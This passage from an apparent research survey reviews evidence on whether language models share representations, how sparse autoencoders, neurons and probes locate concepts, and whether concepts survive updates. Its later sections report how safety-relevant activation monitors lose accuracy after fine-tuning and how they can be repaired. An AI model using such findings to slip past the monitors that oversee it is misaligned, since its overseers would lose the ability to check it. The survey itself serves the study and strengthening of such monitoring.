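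*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each table of similarities consists mostly of each input's similarity to itself, and any two such tables look alike. For random vectors with as many dimensions as there are inputs, CKA is about 0.5. Depth also raises the score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which for models with 24 and 32 layers is the highest of 768 scores.

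To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers, and do this many times. They set a threshold τ that roughly 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is then

*s*_cal = max((*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

Suppose a small model scores 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4, and a large one scores 0.6 with a threshold of 0.55. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.17 to 0.11.

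They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration. More capable language models therefore had more neighbours in common with the vision models, but not more similar distances between those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call the remaining claim, that capable networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

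### Agreement on larger sets of images

With only 1,024 images, two models may choose the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In an example from Koepke and colleagues, both models may match a photograph of a car to the only other car in a small collection. In a large collection, the vision model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

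Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the collection to 15 million images. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in DINOv2, a vision model, and those in OpenLLaMA, a language model, fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 5.8% to 0.1%. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement. The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the images. The researchers conclude that images and text lead to the same broad categories but to different arrangements within them.

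Missing detail in the captions explains part of the gap. When Koepke and colleagues gave the language models longer descriptions, agreement improved, but it levelled off at 100 to 250 words and remained well below the agreement between two vision models. On a measure that ranks all pairs of images by distance, vision and language models agreed only 51–58% as much as vision models agreed with each other. The figure was 77–85% when the comparison covered only images in the same category. This complicates the conclusion that the models share broad categories and little else.

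Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to check whether agreement was still rising. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models did not follow the trend that Huh and colleagues had found. The old trend line, when extended, predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than their average agreement would have. The trend partly continued for a commonsense test and for the prediction of Wikipedia text.

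*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall in overlap at least partly to scale. As the collection grows, the ten nearest neighbours are closer together, so the test depends on finer distinctions. From measurements on sets of 256 to 16,384 images, the paper estimates that a tenfold increase in images leaves about 27% of the overlap between a vision model and a language model, and about 62% between two vision models. Two copies of the same language model with different random starting points keep 98%, while unrelated models would keep only 10%. A finer test can therefore leave agreement almost unchanged, and it reduces agreement more when the models take different kinds of input.

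### Neighbours, trees and distances

Gröger and colleagues found that neighbour overlap survived calibration better than CKA. Neighbour overlap differs from CKA in being local and in ignoring exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) examines which difference matters. It uses a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances. The measure is based on the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. For 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

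After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than chance would produce, and the overlap generally rose with model capability. You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link or neighbour if the models disagreed about its length. If *d*_A and *d*_B are the two lengths, each divided by a typical large distance in its own model, the credit is

*w* = exp(−|ln *d*_A − ln *d*_B| / τ),

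where τ is now a tolerance, and smaller values are stricter. The table shows how much of the original agreement remains.

| Tolerance τ | Credit if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour agreement left | Tree agreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores must fall as the tolerance shrinks, so the decline alone is expected. More importantly, the rise in agreement as models become more capable also flattened, for both neighbours and trees. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

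The global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If it left one out, adding that link and removing a longer one would shorten the tree. In the models they tested, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. The remaining links also matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but there was no clear evidence that their overlap grew with model size.

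### Ordering the criteria

Shi and colleagues organise these measures in a lattice, a partial order in which one criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. Agreement on all distances is at the top, followed by agreement on their order from shortest to longest. The lattice then splits into two branches, one leading to agreement on neighbours and the other to agreement on spanning trees. Suppose three distances are 1, 2 and 3 in one model, and 1, 4 and 9 in another. Their order is the same, so the models agree on every neighbour and on the tree, but CKA can still be below 1. The Platonic hypothesis implies agreement at the top of the lattice, but its main evidence is neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

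The pretrained models do not fit this example, however. Shi and colleagues allowed for any consistent stretching of the distances, but this explained almost none of the disagreement left by a straight-line fit, so vision and language models do disagree about which inputs are further apart.

Shi and colleagues also question how Gröger and colleagues calibrated CKA. The threshold depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance score, even if the models agree best at other layers. A family of models can therefore lose its trend because its chance scores grow quickly. The table shows the correlation between model size and the best CKA score across layers, averaged over vision models.

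| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of the model, the calibrated trend kept its original sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few to establish a trend.

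Even the trend in neighbour overlap depends on how the vectors are prepared before they are compared. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, the trend was 0.84 with this step and −0.92 with ordinary normalisation alone. A claim that larger models converge therefore needs to hold under more than one reasonable way of preparing the vectors.

### Natural or only convergent?

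Neighbour overlap well above chance is evidence against the view that every learner divides up the world in its own way. It can't show whether the shared structure is natural or only convergent, because both hypotheses predict it. The models were all neural networks trained on pictures and text that people had produced. The calibration and the lattice help to establish how much the models agree, but they don't explain why. Overlap also doesn't test for natural latents, since two models can agree on an input's neighbours without having a variable that meets the theorem's conditions.

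The gap between vision and language models fits the convergent hypothesis, under which we'd expect learners with different senses to differ. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that a caption leaves out much of the picture, so the models don't have the same evidence. The limited benefit of longer captions weakens this reply but doesn't refute it, because even 500 words leave out a great deal.

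The apple that the classifier labels a toaster is more direct evidence against one part of the natural hypothesis, the claim that natural abstractions are discrete. If they are, a learner should have either our concept of an apple or a clearly different one, but the classifier seems to have one that is close to ours but not the same. A defender could say that a system that only labels pictures is too limited to need the natural concept. But the classifiers that saw several resolutions were just as specialised, and their concepts appeared much closer to ours.

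A better way to tell the hypotheses apart is to change how a system learns while keeping its surroundings the same. Shi and colleagues did this with a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. With ordinary training, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely enough on neighbours or distances, however many examples they had. When training also penalised large weights, agreement became reliable from 4,096 examples. In this case, more data about the world did not produce agreement without a change to the training method.

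The results for larger image networks were mixed. Without the penalty, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours after 250,000 images, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that they would not reliably agree. A separate experiment compared networks trained on the same kind of images but with different objectives, and all 64 pairs disagreed about neighbours after 500,000 images. The convergent hypothesis would lead us to expect this, but these networks are far from the capable, general-purpose agents that Wentworth's hypothesis is mainly about.

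Models that predict the forces between atoms offer a way to test the objection about human data, because they learn from physics calculations instead of photographs or captions. The evidence so far conflicts. Shi and colleagues cite one study that compared whole structures and found strong agreement between two kinds of model. Another study they cite compared single atoms and found almost no overlap in neighbours. The studies used different measures and data, so it is not yet clear whether the models agree about structures but not about atoms, or whether the methods produced the difference.

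## Does a concept correspond to one variable inside a trained model?

Neighbour overlap measures how similarly two networks arrange their inputs, but it doesn't identify anything in either network as the concept of health. To make an agent value health, a designer has to identify what in the network the goal refers to. Hibbard assumed that an algorithm could match a description such as "John Smith is healthy" to a variable in the agent's learned model. The variables in a neural network are thousands of unlabelled numbers that change with each word it processes. Researchers have several tools for finding concepts among these numbers, but different tools often give different results.

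### Activations, probes and steering directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes each through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token's activation is a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many researchers look for directions in this space that correspond to concepts. To build a probe for truthfulness, they collect true and false answers and find a direction *w* for which the score *w*·*h* is usually higher when the activation *h* comes from a true answer. To steer a model, they add a multiple of a direction to its activations while it runs and check whether its answers become more truthful.

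Both methods require someone to choose the concept and label examples. Researchers have also looked for concepts without labels, at first by studying single neurons, the network's individual units. Anthropic (2023) explained that this seemed hopeless because a single neuron could respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept.

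Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation *x*, calculates a strength *f*ᵢ(*x*) for each of many features, and rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions *d*ᵢ:

*x̂* = Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ + *b*,

where *b* is a constant. Training reduces the error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² plus a penalty for using many features at once, so most strengths are zero for any given token. The full set of features is called a dictionary. Researchers work out what a feature means by reading the passages that activate it.

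### Splitting and absorption

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on the size of its dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a feature for punctuation marks. In a larger dictionary, feature splitting may produce separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if punctuation in general is what affects the network's behaviour. In a related failure, called absorption, a general feature stops responding to some of the cases that have features of their own. For example, a feature for numerical quantities may stop responding to dates and percentages.

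Absorption is more dangerous than a complete split for someone who attaches a value to a feature. A designer who looks for the general feature after a complete split will notice that it is gone, but after absorption it is still there and still seems general. If a feature for injuries stopped responding to burns, an agent that tried to keep the feature inactive would have no reason to prevent burns.

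In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would give a complete list of indivisible features. They trained autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They "stitched" features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how accurately the smaller autoencoder rebuilt activations. A feature that reduced the error had supplied missing information, while one that increased it duplicated something already there. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Larger dictionaries kept adding new features, so the smaller ones were incomplete.

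The larger dictionaries had a different fault. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The penalty on active features therefore favours the second dictionary, although it has no separate feature for blue.

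Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions in one dictionary, as if they were activations. This "meta-autoencoder" had 2,304 features and used about four of them for each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The experiment shows that many features can be divided, but it doesn't establish that the parts are the network's real building blocks.

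### The same data can give different features

Even if a designer settled on one dictionary size, the features would still depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had a dictionary of 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order. Only their random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired features across the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its direction for reading activations and its direction for rebuilding them were both matched to the same feature in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

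By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Across nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima in training, the same problem that de Blanc had with hill climbing. *Methodological disaster zone*, from Stanford University, adds that even an autoencoder with no error and a fixed level of sparsity would not have uniquely determined features, so better optimisation alone may not solve the problem. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and an older type of autoencoder that Paulo and Belrose also found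 to be more stable.

Features that appear in only one run tend to be harder to interpret, but some are clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a designer who searches a single dictionary for "fairness" and finds nothing can't conclude that the network lacks that concept.

Martin-Linares and Ling tried to isolate a stable core of features. They trained an autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and kept the smallest set of features that accounted for 90% of the measured influence on the model's next-word predictions. They then fixed the directions that detect these features, retrained everything else, and repeated the selection. After seven rounds, the core contained 197 of about 65,000 features. The result shows that these features stayed useful across rounds. It doesn't show that independent runs would find them, because each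 round started with the previous core in place.

### The best detector is not the best way to steer

Even when researchers have labelled examples of a concept, the best direction for detecting it may differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose one number in an activation is higher by 1 for true answers but also rises with an answer's length, while a second number depends only on length. The best probe for truth subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the effect of length. But true and false answers of the same length differ only in the first number, so steering the model towards truth should change only that number. An agent that tried to maximise the probe's score could do so by lowering the second number, which has nothing to do with truth.

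Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, tested how far apart the two directions are in real models. They started from the mean difference Δμ, which is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. They then calculated a range of directions

*w*_λ ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ,

where Σ describes how activations vary among texts with the same label and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, as the subtraction of length did. As λ grows, the direction approaches the plain mean difference. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension.

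The experiments used three open models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and two main concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The steering score was how much a push along a direction favoured true answers over false ones, or positive words over negative ones. A stronger push along any direction can change a model's behaviour more, so the directions were all compared at the strength that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same small amount.

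Probes worked best near λ = τ, where they scored 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference scored only 0.60 to 0.89 as a probe, but the best steering directions were much closer to it, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. In a wider check of ten layers in each model, steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

One possible explanation was that the probes and the steering tests used different texts. For example, the sentiment probe used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt used only the first 24, followed by "Overall, the experience was". Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with matching texts. The table shows how strongly the direction at λ = τ steered each model, as a percentage of the effect of the mean difference.

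| Concept | Model | Best probe score | Steering at λ = τ, original texts | Steering at λ = τ, matching texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.96 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.96 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.97 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.98 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.97 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.98 | 100% | 54% |

In all six cases, the best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The 130% for Gemma is mostly because the mean difference was weaker: its effect fell by two-thirds without the original instruction in the prompt. The exact location of the best steering direction was less stable. With the original texts, a direction between the two extremes changed sentiment 27% to 56% more than the mean difference did, but with matching texts this advantage disappeared in two models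 and shrank in the third.

A third concept, "unknown", separates questions a model can answer correctly from those it can't. Steering towards "unknown" made the models decline to answer many questions they had been getting wrong, but mainly where their answers had been inconsistent. The share of refusals rose by 18 to 44 percentage points when a model had rarely repeated its wrong answer, and by only 2 to 5 points when it had nearly always repeated it. For this concept, steering with the probe worked about as well as steering with the mean difference in two of the three models, so the gap between detecting and steering varies by concept.

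### Moving a concept to another model

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether a direction from one model works in another. They fitted linear maps between the models' activations, using ordinary sentences with no labels for truthfulness or sentiment. To use model A's probe on model B, they mapped B's activations into A's activation space and applied the probe there. De Blanc's φ likewise maps from the new model to the old one. A steering direction must instead be mapped from A to B, because it has to change B's activations.

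The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe scores 0.96, a transferred probe that keeps 85% scores about 0.89. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean differences. In 11 of 12 cases, this was a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept. The pattern was similar for "unknown".

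The result in 11 of 12 cases is weaker evidence than it appears. The cases come from only three models and two concepts, so they are not independent. Nine of the 12 were inconclusive under categories that Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance. The probe scores were also near the maximum, which makes losses look small. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65% to 79% and did better than steering in nine cases. The maps were less accurate for the texts about truthfulness and sentiment than for ordinary sentences, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

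If the pattern holds, an agent that changes models may be able to use its old concept more reliably to recognise truthful answers than to produce them. That would help with goals that only require evaluating outcomes, although a probe that works on ordinary text may fail when an agent optimises against it.

### Concepts that move with context

A probe or steering direction represents a concept as a fixed direction, but the activation for a word depends on the words around it. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied this in 23 language models from six families. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and into five others that brought up the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge about it. They then measured the shift in the word's activation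 from the neutral sentence to each of the others.

The most common direction of shift for a context accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation, whereas all the shifts would be parallel if the context simply added the same thing to every concept. Abstract words tended to shift in more unusual directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to shift less, though these correlations were modest.

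The relations between the shifts were more consistent across models than this variety suggests. Suppose "grief" moves much like "sorrow" and very little like "hammer" in one model. We can then predict how "grief" will move in a second model by averaging the shifts of other words there, giving "sorrow" a large weight and "hammer" a small one. Hu and colleagues predicted shifts in three models this way, and the method did much better than it did with shuffled weights.

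It might therefore be better to identify a concept by its relations to other concepts rather than by a single direction, just as we can locate a town by its distances from several others. But predicting shifts better than chance is far easier than picking out one concept precisely enough for an agent to optimise it. The words were also all English, and the models learned from similar kinds of text.

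### Are single neurons clearer?

Some researchers now think the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts developed in small steps. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

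Other evidence supports part of this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's workings can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. Using neurons also requires no second network, so the description doesn't depend on an autoencoder's size or starting weights. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that a short description of a neuron was enough to distinguish passages it responds to from random text with 95% accuracy.

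*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for John the Evangelist and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Its effect on the output is the same in both cases, but someone who cared about the evangelist would not want an agent to value whatever activates this neuron.

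Even if each neuron has only one function, a concept can involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. The LessWrong essay *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, reports how many neurons must stay active for each token in 23 models to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons falls from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. These counts don't test Cammarata's figure of 90%, because a model could need many neurons that each have one clear function. They do suggest that a designer who wants to attach a value to a broad concept will often have to find a group of neurons.

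In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that the neurons they selected were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but about as good as trained methods at steering the model's behaviour.

### Splits in the tool, the network and the world

When the feature for punctuation splits into three, only the autoencoder has changed, not the network or punctuation itself. Commas and full stops are distinct, but the larger dictionary gives an agent that valued punctuation no new reason to prefer one to the other. By contrast, when Damour showed that jade was two minerals, collectors learned something about the stones that could reasonably change what they wanted.

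A concept can also split within the network itself. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars, even though the cars were the same. An agent given a larger network could treat a sports car and a delivery van as different things, and would then have to decide whether it valued them equally.

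To tell these cases apart, a researcher can keep the network fixed and train new autoencoders with different sizes and starting weights. If only some of them separate two concepts, the choice of autoencoder probably explains why the concepts have separate features. If all of them do, the researcher can check whether the network uses the distinction, for example by switching off a feature for jadeite and seeing whether answers about jadeite change while answers about nephrite stay the same.

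When a feature splits, researchers should run the same analysis on an untrained network to see whether the split appears there too, even if each new feature has a clear description. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to human emotions using standard statistics. Probes and sparse autoencoders can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

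These tests can show that a distinction is present in the network, but not that it matters in the world. A network can also lack distinctions that do matter. If its training text rarely separates jadeite from nephrite, every autoencoder may find a single feature for jade, and someone would have to analyse the stones to discover that there are two minerals.

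## Do concepts survive when a model is updated or replaced?

Developers compress trained networks so that they run more efficiently, train them further on new tasks, and eventually replace them. Suppose a designer has found a direction for "injury" in a network's activations and has defined an agent's goal over it. After an update, the designer needs to know whether the network still has the concept and whether the old direction still represents it.

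### Erased, re-encoded or redrawn

An update can erase a concept, so that the network no longer separates injuries from anything else. It can re-encode the concept, so that the network separates the same cases along a different direction. Or it can move the concept's boundary, so that sunburn, for example, stops counting as an injury. Different measurements reveal each outcome:

| What the update did | Old probe on the new network | New probe trained on the new network | Individual cases, after aligning the two networks |
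|---|---|---|---|
| Erased the concept | Fails | Fails | Nothing left to compare |
| Re-encoded it | Fails | Works | Same positions as before |
| Moved its boundary | May work or fail | Usually works | Some have moved |

An update that only re-encodes a concept makes it harder to find, but an update that shifts the concept's boundary would leave the agent aiming at something different, even if the designer found the new direction that represents it.

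Boundary shifts are also the hardest outcome to detect. A new probe learns from people's labels, so if those labels count sunburn as an injury, training will look for a direction that includes sunburn, regardless of how the network itself groups these cases. If the probe scores well, the network still contains the information but may no longer use it in the same way. To detect a shift, researchers have to compare where particular cases fall in the two networks, using cases that weren't used to align the networks.

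### What happens to a frozen probe

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. The probes covered four concepts: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and refusal, which here means distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

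Duan tested twelve kinds of update. Five were quantization methods, which store a network's numbers less precisely to save memory. The other seven were kinds of fine-tuning, or further training. Six of these used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the network's weights. Duan trained add-ons for three tasks (following instructions, refusing unsafe requests, and removing personal information from text) and tested each one both separate from the weights and merged into them. The seventh used QLoRA to train a safety add-on for a quantized model. Three of the quantization methods were available only for Qwen. With six layers and five probes per layer, this gave 2,520 cases.

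Duan scored the probes by AUC, the ranking measure that Sadeghi and Becker also used. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
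| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The cases are far from independent, because merging an add-on changes the network in nearly the same way as running it separately, and the two versions produced almost identical sets of failures. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is too large for this dependence to explain, and it appeared in both models, but the exact percentages might differ for other models.

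Updates also affected some concepts much more often than others. Across all twelve updates, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 8% of cases for refusal, 21% for high-stakes situations, 36% for harmful requests and 57% for personal information. Quantization caused only 16 of these drops in total, so drops this large must have occurred in at least 82% of the fine-tuning cases for personal information and at most 12% of those for refusal.

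Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow feature, close to the surface of the text, and that fine-tuning can easily displace such features. Some of the add-ons also trained the models to rewrite text containing personal information. Direct training can't be the whole explanation, though, because training the models to refuse unsafe requests left the refusal probes comparatively stable.

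To test whether fine-tuning had erased the concepts, Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan then tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map *A* from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to *Ah*, where *h* is a new activation. De Blanc's *U*∘φ has the same structure, but fitting the map is much easier here because the old and new activations are paired by prompt.

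Of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair, and this realignment repaired the other 111. The standard was lenient: a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUC or got back above 0.70. But the repaired probes for personal information scored 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of activations did not help. So in these models, fine-tuning had mostly moved the concepts rather than erased them.

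An average over many texts can hide changes in the cases that matter most to an agent. When thresholds were set so that only 1% of harmless requests exceeded them, the share of harmful requests that the probes caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points after an update, although the probes' median AUC fell by only 0.024. An agent that optimised a probe's score would seek extreme cases, so its goal could change more than the fall in AUC suggests.

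### Describing a concept by its distances to examples

Relative representations, which Luca Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, locate each activation by its relations to a fixed set of examples called anchors. The activation *h*(*x*) becomes a list of angles,

*r*(*x*) = (angle between *h*(*x*) and *h*(*a*₁), …, angle between *h*(*x*) and *h*(*a*ₖ)),

where *a*₁ to *a*ₖ are the anchors. Rotating the whole activation space changes an activation's coordinates but none of these angles. A probe trained on the angles would therefore survive any update that only rotated the space.

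*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tests this on Duan's refusal task. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on two Qwen2.5 models, fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals, and retested the same probes. The table gives the average drop in AUC, in hundredths, as a range across four kinds of fine-tuning.

| Model | Ordinary probes, one layer each | Angle probes, one layer each | Angle probe, six layers combined |
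|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0–9.8 | 4.0–7.4 | 3.3–4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8–8.1 | 6.5–13.0 | 0.1–1.2 |

The results don't support the conclusion that fine-tuning changed the coordinates but preserved the relations between texts. In the larger model, angles from a single layer did worse than ordinary probes. Bakker and Louizos also measured the angles from new activations to the anchors' old activations, so the angles weren't relations within the updated model. When they recalculated the anchors with the updated model, the combined probe did not reliably improve, and in the smaller model its loss after 512 examples rose from about 3.5 to about 6. If fine-tuning had only rotated the space, recalculating the anchors would have removed the loss completely. Much of the benefit may come from combining six layers, but Bakker and Louizos didn't test an ordinary probe that reads all six.

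How well a concept survives depends on the update as well as the concept, which complicates Duan's ranking. Refusal was Duan's most stable concept, with a median loss of only about 0.005. Bakker and Louizos used the same collection of prompts and one of the same models, but their ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.08 after different fine-tuning.

Angles also make it possible to try a probe on a completely different model, though the probe may not work. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct scored 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, close to guessing, while new probes trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.79. A replacement model can therefore contain the information an agent's goal depends on without relating it to the anchors in the same way as the old model did.

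### Stability across the stages of training

Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant in several stages. The developers of Tulu 3, an open model based on Llama-3.1-8B, first fine-tuned it on example answers, then trained it to prefer better answers to worse ones, and finally used reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's concepts at each stage.

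They did not assume that a concept is a direction. At each layer, they grouped the activations of up to 100,000 tokens into clusters of any shape and gave each token a degree of membership in each cluster. Two models have similar concepts if they group the same tokens together. The alignment score is

1 − average of |*s*_A(*i*, *j*) − *s*_B(*i*, *j*)|,

where *s*_A(*i*, *j*) measures how similar the cluster memberships of tokens *i* and *j* are in model A, and the average covers all pairs of tokens.

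Alignment stayed above 0.8 across the stages. The first round of fine-tuning caused the largest change, while the models before and after reinforcement learning scored about 0.85 at most layers. Specht and colleagues conclude that most concepts form during the original training and that later stages change them only moderately.

A score of 0.8 means little by itself, and it does not mean that 80% of the concepts survived. If two people each sorted tokens into ten equal groups at random, they would agree on whether two tokens belong together for about 82% of pairs, because both would put most pairs in separate groups. Specht and colleagues' score has a different chance level because it allows for partial membership and for tokens outside every cluster. A more informative result is that the stages of Tulu 3 resembled one another more than Llama resembled Qwen.

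Some individual concepts also fared worse than the overall score suggests. Alignment dropped between layers 14 and 15 and stayed lower until about layer 22. When Specht and colleagues paired clusters from before and after preference training, more clusters went unmatched at layer 15 than at layer 14, and one highly ranked pair matched the beginnings of names with equality symbols. The clustering may have caused some of these mismatches, just as sparse autoencoders can find different features in the same network. But *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning changed a model most in its middle and late layers, in both the direction that separates reasoning from factual recall and the activations as a whole.

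Another method tries to measure re-encoding and changes in a concept's extent separately. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) enclose a concept's examples in a cone around their average direction. The cone rotates if an update re-encodes the concept and widens if the examples become more varied. They found that reinforcement learning on maths and on questions about images left most cones nearly unchanged and sharpened a few at particular layers.

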